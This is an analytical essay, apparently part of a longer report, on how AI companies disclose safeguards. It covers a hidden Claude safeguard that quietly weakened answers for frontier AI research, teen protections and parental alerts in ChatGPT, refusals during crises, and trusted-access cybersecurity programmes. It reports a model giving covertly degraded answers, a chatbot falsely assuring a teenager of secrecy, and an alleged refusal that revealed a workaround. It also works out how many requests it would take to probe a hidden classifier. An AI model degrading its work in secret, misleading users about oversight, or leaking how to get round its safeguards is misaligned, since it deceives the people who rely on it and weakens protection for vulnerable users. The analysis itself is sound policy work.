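Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate would be much higher for those few organisations than for customers on average. If they used Claude as much as the average customer, they would send less than 0.1% of all requests, so the safeguard would weaken at least 30% of the answers they got. If they used it ten times as much, the figure would still be at least 3%. A laboratory among them could easily base a month of work on several weakened answers.

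Anthropic published the rule but kept each use of it secret. In principle, that is more honest than ChatGPT's routing, because Anthropic had described both the subject and the method in advance. But the disclosure was a poor warning, because few of the people who might need it would read that far into a system card, and those who did couldn't use it to tell a deliberately weakened answer from one that was just bad.

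A few readers were enough to spread the news, and criticism began within hours of the release. Anthropic soon told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. Its spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company published a revised card on 11 June, two days after the first.

The new policy kept the restriction, but users now receive a notice every time a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API receive a reason. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company replaced its description of the safeguard and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. Without that log and people such as Willison who had copied the original paragraph, later readers could have thought the safeguard was always meant to be visible to users.

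### Anthropic's reason for hiding it

Anthropic explained why it made the safeguard invisible in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and chose an invisible safeguard because it would cause very few false positives.

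For example, suppose 250 requests in every million actually seek help with frontier model development. Anthropic could use a narrow classifier, which flags only the clearest cases, or a wide one, which also catches disguised requests. The 300 in the first row is Anthropic's estimate, and the other numbers are invented.

| Design | Requests flagged | Correctly flagged | False positives | What a wrongly flagged user gets |
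|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and hidden | 300 | 200 | 100 | A weakened answer that looks like Fable 5's best |
| Narrow and visible | 150 | 50 | 100 | An answer from Opus 4.8, with a notice |
| Wide and visible | 3,000 | 200 | 2,800 | An answer from Opus 4.8, with a notice |

In the second row, people who see the notice reword their requests until most of them pass. The company can widen the classifier to catch the reworded requests, but the classifier then flags 28 times as many innocent requests as the hidden design did. If the only goal were to catch the same 200 requests while disturbing as few innocent people as possible, the company should hide the safeguard.

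But the false positives in the first and third rows do different amounts of harm. A developer who sees that Opus 4.8 has taken over might lose five minutes rewording the request or trying another product. A developer who doesn't know that the code is deliberately poor could spend an eight-hour day looking for the fault. On those figures, 100 hidden false positives waste over three times as much time as 2,800 visible ones. Hiding the safeguard would waste less time if most weakened answers were only slightly worse, but then it wouldn't do much to slow down a competitor.

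The table also leaves out everyone who wonders whether a safeguard has acted. Suppose that 50,000 of the million requests concern machine learning, that 5% of ordinary answers contain a noticeable flaw, and that all 300 weakened answers do. Users would see about 2,485 ordinary flawed answers and 300 deliberately weakened ones. Someone who got a flawed answer and knew only these figures would estimate the chance that it was deliberately weakened at about 11%. Although the safeguard affects 0.6% of machine-learning answers, it gives users a reason to suspect every flawed one.

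Anthropic also cited time pressure in its explanation. The same pressure applied to its visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. It wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, and would reduce the mistakes later. To save time, it accepted more false positives in those two areas and kept its safeguards for frontier model development secret, though it could also have released the model later.

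A wide classifier can be narrowed later. Anthropic cut its biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, with the notices still in place. This suggests that some of the extra false positives from a visible safeguard are temporary, whereas the doubt created by a hidden one lasts as long as the safeguard does. Anthropic may not be able to do the same for frontier model development, where a student's training code may closely resemble a competitor's.

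### How well hiding works against a competitor

A hidden safeguard is harder to probe than a visible one, though a determined organisation could still do it. Suppose that Fable 5's code normally passes some test 80% of the time, and that weakened code passes 60% of the time. A competitor would need roughly 80 answers to each of two wordings to find out reliably whether one triggers the safeguard and the other doesn't, compared with one answer to each if the safeguard displayed a notice.

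That is an obstacle for a person working alone, but 160 requests are trivial for a company that trains frontier models, and its engineers routinely run such comparisons. Weakening the answers further would make them easier to detect. If the pass rate fell to 40%, about 20 answers to each wording would be enough. Students and small research groups caught by mistake would be the least able to detect the safeguard.

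Once a competitor had found the boundary, it would face a narrow classifier that Anthropic hadn't made robust. Kerckhoffs warned against designs like this, which depend on the enemy not learning the method. Anthropic's best reply would be that if AI models are improving every few months, a safeguard that delays a rival by several weeks may be useful even if it eventually fails.

A company could also compromise by delaying the notice. If users learned the next day which of their requests a safeguard had affected, someone testing ten wordings one at a time would need ten days instead of a few minutes. In the Kenyan experiment, where people learned their result once a week, those who hadn't seen the formula mostly guessed wrong about it. But a chatbot user with many accounts could send a thousand wordings on the first day, so delays would help only if the company also limited the number of attempts.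 Delays would also leave an innocent developer working with the weakened answer for a day.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics worried mainly about the research. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down work that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Weakened code can cause more trouble than a refusal because it may run without errors. A researcher comparing two ways of training a model might blame the second for poor results that were really caused by a fault in the code Fable 5 wrote for it. If the researcher publishes the comparison, the fault affects people who have never used Claude. Outsiders who measure how much AI speeds up AI research could similarly mistake the effect of the safeguard for the limit of the model's ability.

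Anthropic intended the safeguard only for frontier work, but critics doubted that it would affect only that work. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined Fable 5 becoming "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research, but nobody outside the company could check this. The 0.03% figure was an estimate of all the requests the safeguard would affect, whether correctly or by mistake. Anthropic's staff could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests, but without hearing from the users, they would have had to guess each user's purpose.

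Other critics thought the safeguard was meant to protect Anthropic's business. The company's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior".

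Anthropic said it feared speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who may lack similar safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this danger was. The company may well have believed this and also wanted to protect its lead. A heading elsewhere in the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", so competition was at least part of how Anthropic described them. Cofone and Strandburg's question about pretexts can be asked about each thing Anthropic could have disclosed. Anthropic announced the ban on frontier model development, and that announcement would help few people evade it. A notice on each flagged request would help people evade the ban, so Anthropic had a real security reason to withhold those notices, whatever its reason for the ban.

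Making the safeguard visible answered the first two objections much better than the third. A researcher who sees the notice won't mistake an Opus answer for one from Fable 5, and can report a false positive. But the notice doesn't address the objection that Anthropic shouldn't restrict competitors at all. Willison welcomed the change but still wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### What can be said for a hidden safeguard

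The critics did not answer every argument for hiding a safeguard's action from the user. Anthropic pointed out that it most needs to stop the users who are most willing to break its terms. Someone who uses Claude to develop a competing model after agreeing not to has a weak claim to be told when the attempt has failed. A company could also ban the account, but the user can open another and will know that the old one attracted attention.

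Users are also used to limits they can't see. Companies train their models to avoid some subjects and styles. They don't notify users each time this training shapes a reply, and they couldn't, because they often can't tell when it does. But training applies to everyone who uses a model, and outside testers can measure its effects. Anthropic's hidden safeguard would have singled out particular requests and given the user a worse version of the product they had been using a minute earlier. Anthropic would have known when this happened and could have told the user.

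The case for hiding a safeguard from users is strongest when three conditions hold: successful misuse would do great harm, the classifier is almost never wrong, and an innocent person who gets a weakened answer would suffer little harm. The Fable 5 safeguard clearly didn't meet the third condition, and Anthropic was unsure about the first. A request for help making a nerve agent might better meet the first condition, but the danger to a wrongly flagged person can also be greater. For example, vague advice after a pesticide spill could endanger a farm worker's health, which is worse than losing a day to debugging. Anthropic used visible fallbacks for biology and chemistry from the start, even though the harm it feared there was at least as serious.

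### Whether notices led to more misuse

After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers to respond to new threats. Its account of the trade-off would predict this increase, but the warning is not a measured result, and its wording could cover Anthropic's other classifiers too. The public complaints show how people reacted when they learned about a hidden safeguard, but not whether more people got around the safeguards once they could see them working.

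The companies are in a better position to find out, by adapting the randomised test of refusal notices suggested earlier. Anthropic would do better to keep the classifier fixed and vary how soon users receive the notice than to compare June's hidden version with the visible one that replaced it. It couldn't learn much from that comparison, because the classifier may have changed along with the notice. Even with the randomised test, the company might never learn whether the answers that got through had helped a competitor.

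These three cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because a safeguard that a company never mentions and that leaves no trace doesn't draw complaints. People found out about ChatGPT's routing by asking the model, about the Codex fallback by reading logs, and about the Fable 5 safeguard because Anthropic had described it. Anthropic had disclosed more about its safeguard than OpenAI had about the ChatGPT routing, including an estimate of how many requests it would affect, and that disclosure set off the criticism. Another company could conclude that it should tell users when a safeguard acts, or that it should leave the safeguard out of its system card.

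## Disclosure to children, teenagers and people in crisis

The people who complained about hidden safeguards wanted notices they could read and act on. A six-year-old may not be able to do either. A teenager usually can, but may use what they learn to avoid help. An adult in crisis may take in only one sentence of an explanation they would normally follow easily.

### A child's evolving capacities

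Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises parents' right and duty to guide a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Under this principle, parents decide less as the child becomes more able to decide. This suggests that a safety system's explanations should shift gradually from the parent to the child, rather than all at once at 18.

What a child can understand also depends on the subject. A ten-year-old may grasp that a chatbot won't help anyone make fireworks, but not that a company's staff might read a message and tell a parent about it. So a company can explain a rule and its purpose to quite young children, but needs to take more care when explaining who reviews their messages. UNICEF includes transparency among the requirements in its guidance on AI and children, and wants companies to explain their systems in language that suits a child's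 age.

### Advice for five age groups

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives more specific advice in its Children's Code. The code concerns personal data and doesn't oblige a company to explain a refusal. But *Transparency*, one of its 15 standards, also covers a service's terms, policies and community standards, where a chatbot's rules usually appear.

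| Age | What the child gets | What the parent gets | If the child tries to weaken a privacy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Audio or video prompts | Full privacy information | Advice to leave it alone or get help from a trusted adult |
| 6–9 | Cartoons, video or audio on the basics of the service and of privacy | Full information, plus materials for explaining it to the child | What would happen and the risks, then the same advice |
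| 10–12 | Full information for their age, in writing, video or audio | Full information | What would happen and the risks, then the same advice |
| 13–15 | Full information for their age, in writing, video or audio | Full information, to sit alongside the child's | The same explanation, and a prompt to ask an adult and not go ahead if worried or confused |
| 16–17 | Full information for their age, in writing, video or audio | Full information, to sit alongside the child's | The same explanation, and a prompt to check with an adult or another trusted source |

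From the age of ten, children should also be able to switch to a version for an older or younger group, which helps both weak and strong readers of the same age.

The ICO lets companies give young children less detail, but not to hide how they use the child's data. A parent's version can therefore be more detailed than the child's without contradicting it. If an eight-year-old and a 16-year-old both ask how the poisons in detective stories work, and a chatbot will explain only part of it, it might tell the younger child, "I don't explain how to make poisons, because they can hurt people. A grown-up can help you find out more." It might tell the older one, "I don't explain how to make or use poisons, because someone could use the answer to hurt themselves or another person. I can explain how doctors treat poisoning." Both children learn the same rule and its purpose, but not how the classifier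 works.

Parental monitoring needs its own explanation. The ICO's *Parental controls* recommends telling children under 13 that a parent is being told what they do online to help keep them safe. From age 13, the material should explain how the service works and how it balances the parent's rights against the child's privacy. Children of every age should see an obvious sign, such as a lit icon, while monitoring is active. Parents should also get material about the child's right to privacy. A companion ICO checklist, also titled *Parental controls*, warns that leaving children unaware of the controls risks breaching both data protection law and the UN convention.

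All this assumes that the company knows how old a user is. According to the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code*, how certain a company must be of a user's age depends on the risk, and a company can instead apply the code's standards to everyone. This is often easier for refusals, since an adult can read a message written for a 13-year-old. It doesn't work for alerts to parents, because the company has to know which users are children and who their parents are.

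### What OpenAI tells teenagers

OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13, so only the two oldest groups should be using it. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, which contain four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals. It should also encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be transparent by setting clear expectations. Because safety takes priority, a company could cite it as a reason not to be transparent.

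OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It is a set of extra safeguards and features within ChatGPT, not a separate app. These apply to an account if the user gives an age from 13 to 17 or if a prediction system estimates that the user is under 18.

OpenAI discloses part of how ChatGPT predicts a user's age. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* names signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed, but not how much each one counts. Users moved into the teen version get an email and a prompt to verify their age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* adds that users can check whether their account has the extra safeguards, and that adults can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

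That notice works well for a 30-year-old whom the system has mistaken for a teenager, but badly for a 15-year-old whom it has correctly identified despite a false date of birth. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, users moved to the teen version because of their predicted age get the age prompt instead of the introduction that other teenagers see. So the 15-year-old learns how to leave the teen version but not what it does. OpenAI could easily add a second sentence about the protections without revealing anything secret.

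The introduction says little about safety. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, describes five pop-ups. Most are about learning, images, and choosing a colour and voice. The wellbeing pop-up says that ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics and may remind the user to take a break. The quoted wording doesn't mention alerts to parents.

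The teen version doesn't seem to adjust to maturity either. Common Sense Media compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or subjects. Its testers also tried to get ChatGPT to move accounts registered to 19-year-olds into the teen version. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 messages on subjects such as middle-school homework and locker combinations, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. The system might have reacted later, because the trials were short and one of the signals OpenAI uses is how long an account has existed. But a parent who saw ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old would reasonably assume that the teen protections were on.

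### A test of the parental alerts

A parent who links their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can manage some settings but can't read the teenager's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The parent may get an alert if trained staff find a serious concern about self-harm or signs of disordered eating. Some actions against an account over violence can also lead to an alert. The alert names the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be mistaken, but it argued in a blog post quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* that alerting a parent unnecessarily is better than staying silent.

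Common Sense Media tested these alerts in the weeks after the August launch and published the results in October. The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and played teenagers in a crisis over suicide, self-harm or eating, for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

OpenAI replied that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. In a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it said that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but didn't publish how many of each. The finding would be serious if eight accounts had been linked long enough, but a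 slow review could explain it if only one or two had.

Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers used for weeks:

- Before the launch, one account sent 990 messages, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant crisis resources. The parent got two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after.
- After the launch, a second account sent 450 messages, of which 251 warranted crisis resources. The parent got two alerts, each within an hour of testing on that subject.

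Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework might trigger no alert on first mentioning suicide. The test can't establish that conclusion, because the accounts with a long history had also been linked for a long time, and either could explain the alerts. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking an account, using it only for homework for a month and then describing a crisis.

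Whatever the cause, the dispute exposed a possible delay that families needed to know about. A worried parent who links the accounts on a bad evening will probably assume that the alerts work at once, but they may take up to a few hours to become available. OpenAI added this warning to its help page only while it was reviewing the assessment, when the parental controls had existed for about a year.

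Parents may have misunderstood other features too. Study Hours, a schedule that parents can set, starts eligible new chats in a tutoring mode, but testers found that a teenager could leave that mode by deleting one word from their message. OpenAI's help centre had accurately described the feature as choosing how chats start, but most parents would expect a schedule they set to be binding. OpenAI announced the alerts about eating disorders on 18 August and started them on 10 September, but didn't tell parents when they started. The ICO's advice not to promise protections that a service doesn't routinely uphold fits both cases. Parents also have to find and use the controls. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky write that most families get no help from such controls because people don't understand or adopt them.

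The assessment rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for all under-18s, but OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the testers' institute, which makes a bias against the company less likely.

### What teenagers know about alerts, and what they confide

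A teenager with a linked account has had some warning, because the parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager unlinks them. The teenager can also see which settings are on and ask ChatGPT which controls apply. But a 13-year-old who accepted an invitation may not remember six months later that it included alerts, and OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a reminder that stays on the screen.

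The chatbot can also mislead teenagers about whether their parents will be told. During Common Sense Media's test, ChatGPT told the user of a linked 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact their parents, although alerts were on. Leong (2026), in *ChatGPT For Teens Deemed Unacceptable Risk In New AI Safety Audit*, reports that it promised secrecy multiple times. The reply may be literally true, since OpenAI's staff, not the model, decide whether to send an alert, but a teenager would still take it to mean that nobody will tell their parents.

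A company might want to let teenagers believe their conversations are private, because teenagers who feel safe say more, and staff can't act on a danger that nobody mentions. An experiment partly supports this reasoning. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a medical visit to 562 Californian high-school students and varied what the doctor said about privacy. The share of students who said they would come back was 53% when the doctor didn't mention privacy, 62% when the doctor promised confidentiality with stated exceptions, and 72% when the promise had no exceptions.

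Stating the exceptions therefore scored ten percentage points lower than an unlimited promise, but nine points higher than saying nothing. A company whose staff can alert parents can't honestly make the unlimited promise, so it must either state the exceptions or say nothing, and the students preferred to hear the exceptions. The comparison is rough because the students were imagining a visit to a doctor. Many teenagers may assume that a chatbot is private unless someone tells them otherwise, in which case saying nothing would work better for a chatbot than it did for the doctors.

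But the impression that a chat is secret lasts only until the first alert. A psychologist interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) said that when she has to escalate a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and resolves not to tell her anything more. A therapist can work to repair the relationship over the following months, but she doubted that an AI could. A teenager who learns about alerts from an angry parent may stop confiding in the chatbot, and perhaps in the parent too.

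Some teenagers also have good reason to avoid an alert. One of Common Sense Media's fictional users lived with an abusive father and said that contacting him would put her in danger. If she knew that an alert might go to him, she could choose a helpline or a teacher instead of unknowingly triggering an alert that could endanger her.

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long an alert should take. OpenAI can safely publish the type of danger, the human review, the expected delay and what the parent will see, but not the phrases and scores that send a conversation to reviewers, because those would show a teenager how to describe a crisis without setting off the detector. A notice shown when the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, and again when a conversation turns to self-harm, might read: "If trained staff think you could be in serious danger,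 they may tell your linked parent what kind of danger it is. They won't show them this chat. If telling your parent would make things worse, here is someone else you can talk to."

### Refusals during a crisis

Adults in distress can usually understand the same rules as other adults, but sometimes only once the distress has eased. Tang and colleagues studied how chatbot refusals affect people who seek mental health support. In August 2025 they surveyed 53 American adults, 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The study is good evidence of how refusals can hurt people, but not of how often they do. Only 13 of the surveyed users had met a refusal in such a conversation, and the example refusals that everyone judged came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are easier to find than good ones.

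Interviewees disliked refusals partly because they didn't expect them. One user had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend and was angry and sad when it wouldn't discuss something, because a friend is "supposed to talk to me about everything". Another, who saw it as a tool, still felt "kind of betrayed". A professional said that someone who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

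Both groups therefore wanted chatbots to explain their limits before anyone depended on them. One professional compared this to her own practice of telling every patient at the start that she has to take steps to keep them safe if she becomes very worried that they will kill themselves. Another suggested something like a medicine label, listing signs that the tool has begun to do harm. CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren't good for addressing teens' mental health* summarises an earlier Common Sense Media test of four major chatbots, which found that they didn't clearly disclose their limitations.

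Fairness is one reason to tell people early what a chatbot won't discuss. Another is that they can use the information better before a crisis. A person who reads a paragraph about the chatbot's limits while calm can decide where else they would go. Once they are in despair, they can't use an explanation that long, so the message should put help first and keep the explanation to a sentence.

ChatGPT for Teens followed this only in part. Its replies to Common Sense Media's mental health messages were about half as long as before the launch, but they used more clinical terms and rose from an eighth-grade to nearly a tenth-grade reading level. The reading score measures only word and sentence length, so it doesn't prove that teenagers understood less. Among replies to the 201 messages that warranted a crisis resource, the share naming a crisis line fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging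 the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the teen version may not have caused these changes.

People in distress also seem to want a refusal to be recognisable. One of Tang's interviewees said that blunt refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer them to soft ones, which change the subject in the chatbot's usual voice. The soft ones were "camouflaged", and she could no longer tell whether the chatbot she relied on was supporting her or a safeguard had taken over. ChatGPT users had a similar complaint about its safety router, which switched models without a label. People rating a single reply in *Let Them Down Easy!* preferred vague answers to open refusals, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day can notice the pattern and start to doubt everything it says.

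A refusal can be recognisable without blaming anyone. Interviewees liked reasons about the system's limits, such as a warning that an AI makes mistakes that could hurt the user. But the reason has to be true. If the chatbot stopped because it detected a risk of suicide, saying only that it is still learning about the subject conceals why it stopped. It could honestly say that it isn't a safe source of help with this, and that the person has done nothing wrong by raising it.

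The referral that follows can also do harm. Some interviewees felt dismissed when given a standard crisis number, and one avoided the American crisis line because she feared it would track her location or send the police. Professionals still thought a referral was safer than an improvised reply from the chatbot, but one recommended naming two services and asking which the person would be more likely to use. Tang and colleagues worry that laws such as California's SB 243, which requires referrals to crisis services, will encourage standard messages that protect the company better than the user.

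### Explaining a purpose without naming an exception

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave him guidance on ending his life. They also allege that the chatbot had indicated what kind of stated purpose would make such requests acceptable, and that he then used it. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations. In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

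If the family's account is right, he learned how to get past the safeguard from a refusal that was meant to be helpful, so he didn't have to probe for a way around it. It would also be hard to blame a distressed 16-year-old for using a workaround he learned from the product itself.

A chatbot can explain such a refusal by giving the purpose of the rule: "I don't give this information, because someone in danger could use it to hurt themselves, and I can't tell who is in danger." This explanation is true whoever is asking, and it doesn't suggest anything the user could claim in order to get an answer. If the chatbot instead says that its answer would be different if the user had a different reason for asking, the user can type a new reason in a few words, whether or not it is true. In the models of gaming, a signal that anyone can produce without effort can't separate the people who deserve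 an answer from the people who don't.

Hiding the exception helps only a little. Most of the messages Kireyev found after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and someone who does that often enough may find the exception without being told about it. For information that could kill, it is safer to have no exception that depends on what the user says. The chatbot can offer everyone the same limited help, such as how to support a friend or how to store medicines safely. Bereaved relatives and researchers with honest questions will sometimes get less than they need, so the company has to give them a way to get answers that doesn't rely on a typed claim.

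Some exceptions are safe to disclose. ChatGPT can tell users that adults who verify their age get fewer restrictions, because a teenager can't pass the check just by claiming to be an adult. OpenAI has said publicly that its alerts about violence aren't meant to cover subjects such as gaming, news and political discussion. This reassures a teenager writing about a war for school, and it is of little use to one planning real violence, because the alert follows a ban on the account. Listing these subjects in a refusal would be more dangerous, because people would see the list just as they were looking for another way to ask.

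The distinction also applies to questions. Several of Tang's interviewees wanted chatbots to ask what they meant before refusing, and Common Sense Media criticised ChatGPT for Teens for dropping almost all of its follow-up questions. But a question that offers the user a list of acceptable reasons can reveal an exception as clearly as a statement can. "Are you safe right now?" reveals no exception because it is about the person instead of the request, and an honest answer helps the chatbot decide how urgently to direct them to help.

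## Disclosure to developers, verified experts and outside reviewers

Companies that want to treat some adults differently rely on things they can check, such as whether a request came through an app or the API, who an applicant is, and whether a testing firm has signed a contract. A person's role can bring permission, which means the system will do more for them, and disclosure, which means the company tells them more about how the system works. So far, companies seem to have given experts much more permission than disclosure.

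### One block, several messages

Suppose the pharmacology student's question about atropine sets off the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 5 answers instead, with a notice and a label. According to Anthropic, the student can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the student can either edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

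A developer who sends the same question through the API gets no answer by default. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the API instead returns a response that software treats as successful, with "refusal" as the reason it stopped. One field usually gives the category as cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or other harms. Another contains a readable explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." If the refusal fits no named category, both fields are empty.

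Developers who want an answer anyway can set up a fallback model. The response then names the model that wrote it, and a marker shows where one model took over from another and why. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send new messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those responses have no marker, though they still name the model and their usage records still show the fallback. A tutoring app that checks only for the marker would therefore tell the student about the first switched answer but not the second.

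Giving a category with every refusal also makes automated probing easier, because software can send a thousand wordings and sort the results. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to discourage this, but the charge is small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for that model. At that price, a thousand refused requests of 412 tokens each, the size of the example in the developer guide, would cost about $3.30. Rate limits and action against accounts probably deter attackers more.

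Developers who use OpenAI's models often learn less about any one request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if a customer's traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may suspend access to the models it rates as most capable at hacking. Requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy", which doesn't identify the request that led to the suspension. Suppose one of the 10,000 people using a coding assistant sends the suspicious requests. If the developer labels each person's requests with an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only that person, after human review and warnings. Otherwise all 10,000 may lose access to the model for up to a week, unless the developer persuades OpenAI's support staff to restore it sooner.

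Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain can also get the error for a single request. This gives them a clearer signal than other customers get, although OpenAI is less able to review their past traffic for signs of probing.

Users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex see a message instead of a code. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI may tell them that a request needs additional safety checks and offer a faster, less capable model. The request itself or a series of earlier ones can cause the check, and the message doesn't indicate which.

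### How trusted access works

OpenAI launched its trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI pointed out that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. A freelance researcher who looks for flaws in online shops, with the owners' permission, would join Blue as follows:

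1. The researcher subscribes to a paid plan and registers at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key.
2. They verify their identity and show that they are at least 18.
3. OpenAI reviews the application, including the intended work and the risk.
4. Once approved, they turn Daybreak on for the requests that need it. In the Codex app it is off by default, and the standard safeguards apply until they do.

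The two tiers relax different parts of the safety system. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, has automated screening and is also trained to refuse some requests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the screening but leaves the trained refusals. Red adds access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested all three setups on advanced requests, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue may help far more with ordinary defensive work, which this test didn't cover.

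Anthropic's Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks Fable 5's safety classifiers. Anthropic at first offered it by invitation only, through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos that June. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from a single level of access to three tiers that include Mythos models. The table combines the current terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with OpenAI's.

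| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What it then allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended work and, for individuals, a security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, though not on the stronger Astra models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals of authorised attacks on other models |
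| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations, and account security | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, plus background checks on staff | Authorised attacks and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, with up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

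Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers don't change the biology safeguards. A toxicologist needs the separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic says gives professionals access to Mythos and other models with more permissive biology safeguards. The pharmacology student probably wouldn't qualify.

### What members learn

Approved users don't appear to get a fuller account of the rules than the public does. Anyone can read OpenAI's list of the models that refuse less in each tier, and Anthropic's list of activities that no tier permits, such as extortion. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* publicly identified the kinds of blocks that approval could lift. Both companies warn approved users that safeguards may still stop legitimate work, but neither company's terms offer them the thresholds or signals that trigger those blocks. Large customers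 may get private briefings that the terms don't mention.

A Daybreak member whose request fails can send it again with Daybreak on. If the model then answers, one of the safeguards that Daybreak relaxes probably blocked the first attempt. Members can therefore infer something that outsiders can't, namely which layer acted, though not where its threshold lies.

Anthropic also publishes detailed eligibility rules. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and recent evidence of client work. Publishing these rules is fairly safe because applicants can't easily fake a year-old company or two certificates, though a criminal could register a company and wait a year. OpenAI names only broad factors for individual applicants, such as identity, risk and intended use.

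### Admissions, mistakes and appeals

Apart from Fortune's count of 200 firms, few figures on admissions are available. Anthropic has announced that it is expanding Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives a target of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, not a count of members. Neither company's terms give the number of applicants it has rejected, the share it rejected by mistake or the share of appeals that succeeded. Publishing those figures wouldn't help anyone get past a safeguard.

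Both companies acknowledge that their vetting can make mistakes. In July, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants and offered an appeal form. Its current terms let rejected applicants reapply after seven days. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak Blue after finding a fault in its verification process, then apologised and asked them to apply again. It also tells applicants that its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

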